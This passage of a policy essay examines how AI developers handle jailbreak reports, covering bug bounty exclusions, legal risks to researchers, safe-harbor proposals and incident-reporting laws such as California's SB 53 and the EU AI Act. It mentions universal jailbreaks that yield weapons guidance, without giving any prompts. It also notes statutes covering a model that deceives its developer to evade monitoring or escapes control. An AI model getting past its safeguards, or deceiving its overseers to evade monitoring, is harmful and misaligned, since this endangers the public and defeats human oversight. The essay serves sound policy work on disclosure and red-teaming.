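| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies may be more willing to accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers than of flaws that hurt other people. Model extraction threatens a developer's own property, and nearly every policy that mentions it accepts reports of it. Jailbreaks mostly endanger outsiders, and only 3 of the 11 companies that mention them accept such reports. Piao and colleagues suggest, less cynically, that companies readily accept anything they can describe as a breach of an existing security goal. Leaked data is easier to recognise as a breach than a rude or false answer. The counts fit both explanations, though the near-even split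 on harmful output is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

The companies' stated reasons for exclusion mostly support the developers' public case. Eight said such reports showed too little impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reliably reproduced. Only two said they could not patch it.

Companies that accept reports of AI flaws usually pay for them much as they do for ordinary bugs. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary bugs of similar severity, nine paid more than for most ordinary bugs, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary bug. The main obstacle for someone reporting a jailbreak is therefore getting it accepted.

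A published policy is only a rough guide to what a company does. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had patched prompt injection flaws even though its policy didn't mention AI. Some companies may have had a reporting channel that the researchers missed, though someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed it too. The figures also predate OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme.

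### What companies gain from silence

Developers advertise how well their models resist attack, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to grade successful jailbreaks as minor, and since the companies do the grading, outsiders can't easily check it. Since the June shutdown, a developer can also lose its product for weeks if a finding reaches officials. That gives developers a reason to keep findings from officials, but also a reason to have a reporting process that officials will trust.

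A developer's silence about a flaw can also result from ordinary rules. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, where users have no fix to install. A flaw in ChatGPT may therefore not appear in the public CVE catalogue, even if OpenAI handled it well.

Developers also want confidentiality for competitive reasons. OpenAI's safety bounty covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, which rivals would like to have but which has little to do with users' safety. Secrecy about filters protects trade secrets as well as the public. A non-disclosure agreement that stops a finder from warning competitors may also leave those competitors exposed while the first developer repairs its own model, though there is no evidence that any company has used one for that purpose.

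The work of sorting reports is easier to document. In the first year of its AI bug bounty, Google received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to change something, so well over a hundred took up staff time without leading to a change. With jailbreaks excluded, the rate for AI reports was similar to the rate across Google's bounties.

AI tools have since made reports much easier to produce, and SecurityWeek describes a surge of them. Google expects to pay less for some individual bugs in 2026 but more in total, after paying a record $17.1 million in 2025. OpenAI has raised its rewards and pays extra for high-quality reports. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and requires a working demonstration of every vulnerability.

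These burdens justify limiting entry and asking for good evidence, but not forbidding publication after a fix, which adds no sorting work for the company. Paying too little also creates a risk. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic's cyber programme is unpaid, so it does little to reduce that risk.

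### Would ignoring a report protect a developer in court?

A developer may also worry that a report will become evidence against it. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of being sued can discourage companies from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this warning, infer that a company has a perverse incentive to leave a jailbreak report unanswered.

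The fear has some basis. In a US negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and that this failure caused the harm. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the crime, but this is much harder if someone had emailed the company about the same misuse six months earlier. A large developer also receives far more reports than it can act on, and after a disaster a lawyer needs to find only the one that warned of it.

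But an ignored email can still be used in a lawsuit. The finder has a copy, the company's servers probably have another, and a court can order either side to produce it, generally even if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company would then have to explain why it did nothing after being warned. In some cases, a court can also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, if the company consciously disregarded a known danger. A company that answered, tested the jailbreak and added a filter would have evidence that it took reasonable care, even if the filter later failed.

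The scholars' warning is more persuasive about what happens after a report arrives. The worst document for a developer might be an internal memo concluding that a jailbreak was dangerous and that fixing it would cost too much. Fear of creating such a memo could lead a company to avoid investigating reports, or to avoid receiving them at all. Without a reporting channel, it might be harder to prove that the company knew of a flaw. But relying on this as a defence is risky, because courts also ask what a company should have known, and a model provider without a channel would have to explain why nearly all its competitors had one.

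Confidentiality terms may offer more practical protection than silence. They make it less likely that an injured person's lawyer will learn that a report exists and ask for it, though they can't keep the report out of court.

It is uncertain how much any of this influences developers. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. It later backed away from the bill, which Anthropic had opposed from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it took the risk of lawsuits seriously, but not that this risk led it to ignore any report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no case in which a jailbreak report helped someone sue a developer. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Lawyers may have advised the company not to respond, but a shortage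 of staff to read reports would explain the silence just as well. Leaving the report unanswered would probably hurt the company in court more than help it.

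## Why independent researchers want legal protection and the right to publish

Reporting a jailbreak can be a legal risk for the researcher as well as the company. The researcher usually has to break the developer's terms of service to find one, and the report is a written admission of that breach. Independent researchers want developers to promise not to punish people who test models in good faith, and to let them publish the results.

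### What outsiders add

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who has led several proposals to protect researchers, argued in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025) that companies' own testing teams, which he called "phenomenal", cannot cover enough on their own. He estimated that about a billion people use AI systems, in tens of languages, and doubted that any company's testers spoke all those languages fluently. Outside testers can also include doctors, lawyers and journalists, who may recognise failures that an engineer would miss.

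The Fable 5 case gives this some support. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the model's safeguards within about three days of release, despite the testing before launch. But Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, so the case is better evidence for more testers than for independent ones.

Independence matters more when the public wants to know how safe a model is. The Federation of American Scientists has complained that companies advertise their models' safety based on internal tests that nobody else can repeat. Government institutes now test some models too, but the public may still hear the results from the developer. For example, Anthropic itself announced CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's new safeguards.

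Researchers also need to publish for their careers, because an academic who spends months on a finding and can never describe it has little to show an employer or a funder. Secrecy takes some pressure off the developer to fix the problem quickly, and it keeps other researchers from checking the work or building on it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who are unsure what they may release sometimes share their findings only with close contacts.

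### Terms of service and lost accounts

The most likely punishment for independent researchers is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others forbade much of the testing that finds jailbreaks, and let the companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason or take legal action. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, though OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, which is understandable but makes the claim hard to check.

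In one public case, Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. He opened two more accounts. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees, but he finished the project. The company also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against users who try to infringe copyright.

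The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how researchers comparing jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

An account ban can interrupt more than one project, because a researcher may use the same account for all their work on that model. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing open-weight models on their own machines, and Longpre and colleagues say this partly explains why so many researchers studied Meta's Llama. However, those tests can't show how well the filters on a closed product work.

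### Computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A developer could argue that a user who jailbreaks its model has exceeded their authorised access, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the law to attacks on AI models is complicated.

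Prosecution has become less likely since May 2022, when the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The department will also decline most cases in which someone merely exceeded the access a contract allowed, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

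The Justice Department's policy leaves several gaps. It restrains federal prosecutors, but a company can still sue, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). A later administration could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval. Because the policy is about security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives biased answers or dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the department's definition to cover such work. A person who posts a working jailbreak to win followers would also struggle to show that they used it mainly to improve safety.

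The closest example Longpre and colleagues give of an AI developer suing a researcher is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large opponent that had sued first, so this is weak evidence that it would sue a graduate student who emailed it a jailbreak. Even so, a student who wrongly assumed that OpenAI wouldn't sue could face serious consequences.

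### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had locks such as DVD encryption in mind, but software is also copyrighted, so researchers feared that the rule might cover an AI model's safeguards. A violation can lead to a lawsuit, and to criminal charges if it is wilful and for profit.

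Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a number of academics asked for one covering research into the trustworthiness of AI. The Office refused, mainly because it thought the researchers were probably not breaking the rule in the first place. It considered three kinds of barrier:

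- **Accounts.** A login system is a genuine lock, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers were using valid passwords, sometimes on new accounts that they had opened after a ban. Most courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the user has no permission.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that slows down to stay under the limit is obeying it.
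- **Safeguards.** A model's filters and training don't lock anyone out, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

The Office concluded that the obstacle to research was the companies' control over their own systems, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. It cited the concession in the 2024 safe harbor paper that legal protection does not stop a company from suspending accounts. It also found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. This is a fair criticism of the researchers' evidence, though abandoned projects rarely leave a record. Longpre and colleagues admit that the experiences they collected came from people who had gone ahead with their research.

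IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official said the Office's refusal to grant the exemption was not a statement about whether the research was good policy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treated the decision as mostly good news, because the Hacking Policy Council had also asked the Office to confirm that common testing methods were lawful under section 1201. An exemption might even have done harm by implying that any testing outside its terms was illegal.

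Section 1201 now looks like the smallest legal risk for people who jailbreak AI models, but it is still a risk. The U.S. Copyright Office was judging a thin record, and a court could disagree with it. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, already disagrees on one point. It thinks that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions, which the developer trained it not to reveal, would count as circumvention. Petitions for the next round were due in August 2026, and supporters of new exemptions must file their first evidence by 7 December, according to the Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

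### When the evidence is itself illegal

Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children carries an especially high legal risk for the researcher, because possessing such an image can be a crime whatever the reason, even if an AI model generated it. The usual advice for reporting a flaw is to attach evidence and show how to reproduce the problem, but here a screenshot could incriminate the researcher, and sending it could be a further offence.

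Few of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed warn people about this. Google's security programme directs people to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that came out of the survey, starts with a question about whether the report involves child abuse material. If it does, the tool lists the authorities to contact and does not accept the report. That stops the material from spreading through the reporting system, but it doesn't help a researcher who has already generated an image while testing for something else.

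A company's promise not to sue does not protect researchers from police action. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to write clear rules for testing models that may produce illegal content, changing the law if necessary. In November 2025, the British government proposed a limited version of this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, which would let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate illegal images. The amendment would not protect a researcher working alone without authorisation.

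### What a safe harbor would promise

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. The idea came to AI partly from campaigns on behalf of people who study social media. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the AI proposals as an extension of the institute's earlier work on social media platforms.

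In 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that covers legal claims and account access. In the legal part, the company agrees not to sue and declares the research authorised under the hacking law. It also gives up any claim under section 1201, waives the terms of service that would forbid the testing, and agrees to vouch for the researcher if somebody else sues. In the part on accounts, the company agrees to try not to penalise good-faith researchers, to offer an appeal to those it suspends, and to restore their access if it made a mistake.

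In return for legal protection, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, stay away from other people's data and report what they find promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved the sole right to decide this at the time.

Legal protection from lawsuits would depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so criminals couldn't gain it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who sold the jailbreak or used it to plan an attack would have no protection. Decisions about blocking accounts are harder, because a company that sees a user extracting weapons advice has to act before it can find out who they are. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could vet researchers in advance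 and answer for any misuse. They also suggest independent review of appeals, which would let a company block first and correct its mistakes later.

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) proposes a broader plan, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A company would refrain from legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules, so researchers would not have to prove their innocence first. The protection would cover safety problems as well as security flaws. The plan also includes legal language for companies to adopt, a standard report form, a way to report anonymously, and a centre to pass reports on.

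### Who has adopted it

The clearest change came before the 2025 plan, when OpenAI read a draft of the 2024 proposal and then extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. A researcher without a university post might reasonably wonder whether their work counts as academic.

Safe harbor clauses are fairly common in AI companies' disclosure policies. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, against 18% of those that don't. But a safe harbor usually protects only work that the policy allows, and few of these policies accept jailbreaks. A researcher might therefore be protected when looking for a way into other users' data, but not when jailbreaking the same company's chatbot.

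In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers whom third parties sue. CyberScoop described it as an attempt to get industry to offer AI researchers protections like those in the Justice Department's policy. The announcement named no developer that had adopted the safe harbor. It listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but customers choose separately whether to adopt the terms.

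The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Someone whose jailbreak works on three closed models would need protection from all three developers. If they also tested the open-weight model through a hosting company, they would need a fourth promise from the host.

### What happened to some reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report, which contained screenshots of the model's answers. These included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

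It is hard to defend a company that sets up an address for such reports and then ignores one this serious. Still, the essay gives one side's account of one email and doesn't mention a second attempt. Rich Mirch had to follow up with sudo's maintainer several times before he got a patch.

Gleave had better access because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and knows people at others. In his experience, companies do listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. He and Barton-Cooper also found that getting a report to the right team often required a personal contact, which most researchers don't have.

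They also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to explain how they produced it. On a separate form for unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. These tools might be adequate for reporting one offensive answer, but not for reporting a technique that produces hundreds.

### What researchers stand to gain

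People who find a jailbreak have reasons to exaggerate it, because a bigger finding brings a larger bounty, more attention and a better chance of publication. Developers have reasons to play it down. Security companies also sell products and services to address the flaws. Tenable gets publicity for its products when it announces flaws in ChatGPT, and HackerOne sells the AI testing it wants companies to welcome. People from HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd helped write the 2025 plan, which recommends that developers offer more bounties and names both platforms as suitable places to run them. The recommendation may be right, but it would also bring both companies business.

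FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it too has more work when developers and governments worry about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The finding is worrying even at the low end of that range. But the total depends on when two combinations count as different jailbreaks, which Google's staff found hard to decide, and researchers have an incentive to count more of them as different.

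Other incentives discourage researchers from scrutinising developers. Researchers worry that offending a company will hurt their chances of a job there, according to a talk on the 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. A testing organisation that depends on developers for contracts or early access may also soften its criticism. Longpre and colleagues add that some researchers choose tamer subjects to avoid trouble, which could leave the study of the most dangerous behaviour to people who don't care about the rules.

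A researcher who overstates a finding can still deserve legal protection. But because researchers may overstate their findings, they shouldn't decide alone how serious a finding is, and neither should the developer.

### Publishing at once

Some people post a jailbreak online without telling the developer first. Longpre says one reason is that they don't want someone else to publish it first. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers post on X because the alternative is a bounty programme that would require them to stay silent. Others may simply not know where to report. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3 of the 12 systems in their survey let people report anonymously.

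These explanations come from people who would prefer finders to report privately. Reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty on the forum Hacker News are closer to first-hand. Users objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Someone who dislikes the terms or declines to take part does not necessarily support publishing jailbreaks immediately.

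A researcher may also publish a flaw to force a quick repair, or out of anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public, and they present the case as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break promises to people who report flaws.

A better argument for immediate publication is that several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so they can hardly complain when a finder doesn't keep one secret. This is probably reason enough to publish a trick that makes a chatbot swear, but the argument fails for a universal jailbreak that gives useful help with weapons, because the people at risk had no say in the developers' policies. Publication would also expose other developers' models, including those of companies that would have accepted a report.

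A finder can announce that a jailbreak exists without explaining how to do it. The academic papers that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed often printed just a few shortened or redacted examples, although one included four complete outputs in an appendix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover only the full prompts and the harmful answers, so that researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Someone worried about being beaten to publication could post a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later be used to prove that it already existed. Until the details come out, readers would have to take the finder's word for how serious the jailbreak is.

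## Why lawmakers want mandatory reports

Until recently, a researcher who found a jailbreak could report it to the developer or post it online, and the developer could fix it, dispute it or ignore it. Three US states and the European Union have now passed laws that require AI companies to report certain events to the authorities. Most of these laws apply only after a serious incident, so they don't cover the typical finding that a researcher reports.

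### The case for compulsion

A company that admits to a serious problem with its model may lose customers and attract lawsuits, while a competitor that keeps quiet about the same problem avoids both. Voluntary reporting therefore puts candid companies at a disadvantage, and the public hears mostly about problems that companies can disclose without much harm to themselves. Requiring every company to report reduces that disadvantage.

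The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) makes a version of this argument. It acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word. Neither law names a developer that hid something, so the findings are better evidence of what lawmakers feared than of what companies had done.

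Lawmakers also argue that a government can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about. The Fable 5 case supports this argument, because officials learned of Amazon's finding when its chief executive talked to them, possibly during a call about something else. A government that relies on such conversations will miss some dangerous findings. It may also have no procedure ready for the ones it does hear about, as the confusion on the afternoon of 12 June suggests.

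When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that without such rules a few companies could "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

### What the rules require

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws also cover developers based elsewhere if people in the three states can use their models.

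A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, uses the same four definitions as California and New York:

- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
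- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of those general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, whether or not they contain AI.

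| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
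| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency agency and attorney general; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Set by each member state | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
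| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None of its own | Voluntary, since 2025 |
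| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since September 2026 |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably take effect later than planned. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice introducing draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for these systems to the dates in the table, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reporting duty is in Article 73, outside the chapter that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as delayed. But the delayed chapter contains the rules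 that define a high-risk system, so companies probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

The American fines are small for the companies that face them. California and New York can fine only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must also report incidents. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these large developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. In the United States, the embarrassment of being sued by the attorney general after a disaster probably deters developers more than the fine does.

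### Incidents count, but most flaws don't

A universal jailbreak that would help someone build a weapon is not an incident under any of the state laws until someone is hurt. Even the theft of a leading model's parameters wouldn't be reportable in California if nobody had died or been injured. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.

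Deception is the only reporting trigger in the state laws that doesn't require harm, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to run fewer tests. But it means California might never learn of worrying behaviour that an outside laboratory provoked on purpose, even though developers would have to report the same behaviour if it occurred in ordinary use.

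The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering flaws, because a company must report an exploited vulnerability even if it can't show that the attack did damage. That duty still applies only after an attack, whereas China requires companies to report even vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to start with incidents, which are rarer than flaws and easier to define. Most reports to Google's AI bounty led to no change, and an agency that received every such report from every developer would soon have a backlog like the one in the CVE system. It would also hold working attacks, many of them on flaws that the developers hadn't yet fixed. These are good reasons not to require a report of every flaw, but they are less convincing for flaws that could contribute to mass deaths.

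Other provisions partly fill the gap. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that kept describing its safeguards as effective after confirming a universal jailbreak might break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the developer could argue that it was still investigating.

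The code of practice also has signatories give the AI Office a report before releasing a model, justifying why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that justification. One example in the code is a "near miss", when a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

### Who would have to hear about the four models?

Suppose the researcher's universal jailbreak works on three closed models and one open-weight model, all large enough to fall under the state laws and the EU's rules. Suppose also that it gets the models to give useful help with a weapon, and that nobody has misused it yet.

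The researcher has no duty to tell anyone, because every rule in the table applies to companies. If the researcher emails all four developers, SB 53 doesn't require them to pass the report to California, and the New York and Illinois laws won't require it either when they take effect. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't apply, because there has been no incident. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty requires evidence of a malicious attack, and it is doubtful whether a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot counts as a vulnerability in a product.

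A developer that had signed the code might have to tell the AI Office about the jailbreak, because it would seem to undermine any claim that the model's safeguards made its risks acceptable, whether or not it counted as a near miss. But the developer initially decides whether its justification still holds, and it may take a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the approved version, and the researcher could have published the technique well before that.

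Suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak on one of the closed models, and one person in Europe dies. The developer would have to report the death to the AI Office, within ten days if it follows the code. Even if the death had happened in California, the state laws probably wouldn't apply, because one death from deliberate misuse isn't a loss of control and is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. If the attack had killed more than 50 people, the developer would have to report it under all three state laws once they were in force.

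Only the developer whose model the criminal used would have to report. The other three developers might not know that their models had the same flaw, and none of these rules requires the authorities to warn them. Under the code, an incident involving a similar model can be a reason for a signatory to update its own risk report, but the signatory would have to hear about the incident first.

The open-weight model creates another gap in the state laws. They apply to whoever trained a model, so a company that only hosts it for customers has no duty under them. Someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards with a little further training wouldn't normally qualify as a frontier developer either.

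### Objections to compulsory reporting

Developers can object that they would have to report the same event several times. After one disaster, a developer might have to notify offices in three states, the AI Office and national authorities in Europe, each with a different deadline. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days and adds to a patchwork of state laws that the Trump administration wants to replace with federal law.

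The overlap is less burdensome than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements in the three states as substantially the same, so a company could write one report that meets the shortest deadline. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the EU's draft guidance also tries to limit duplication. Financial firms that already report computer failures under another law would file an extra AI report only for incidents involving fundamental rights.

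All three states also let a company comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but Congress hasn't passed one yet. New York would still want copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime with independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Still, few events are serious enough to count as critical safety incidents, so duplicate reports should be rare. They would become a burden if lawmakers extended the reporting duty to flaws without agreeing on a common form. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms for AI flaws and incidents have between 7 and 53 fields, and that the information is hard to transfer from one form to another.

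Another objection is that government files leak. Officials discussed the Fable 5 dispute with reporters within days, although Anthropic's own reviewer was the one who publicly described the technique. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government, while New York's office can choose whether to consider them. The laws also instruct officials to restrict access to reports about a company's internal use of its models, but they don't include that instruction for incident reports.

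The states require so little detail that a leak might not help an attacker much. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and, in most cases, whether it involved internal use. The EU's code of practice requires much more from signatories, whose final reports must analyse the cause of the incident, including the inputs used and how they got past the safeguards. After a successful jailbreak, that analysis could amount to instructions for repeating it, so the objection has more force against the EU's approach. But the same detail would help officials understand the problem.

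However, secrecy weakens part of the case for making reports mandatory. Regulators will learn more, but the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. People who use the models may therefore learn little about any particular model.

The most serious objection is that mandatory reporting discourages developers from looking for problems. A developer may already worry that a written record will help someone sue it, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery gives it another reason not to investigate. The Commission replies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and a victim's lawyer can still use the facts in a report.

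Careful drafting is a better way to keep developers from delaying or avoiding reports. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when it began. The code goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and it expects them to tell users and other outsiders how to report them. None of these rules would make a developer search hard for flaws that haven't caused harm, and a duty to report every flaw might make it search less.

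### Protection for people who report

The state laws set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but they may choose whether to read those from the public. The laws don't protect outside researchers from lawsuits or bans.

SB 53 gives employees much more protection than outsiders. It forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This applies even if no incident has happened. If a company ignored an outsider's report of a dangerous jailbreak, an employee on its safety team might have legal protection for passing the report on, even though the person who found the jailbreak had none.

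Signatories to the EU code promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules such as respecting users' data and not using findings as threats. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. It may ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

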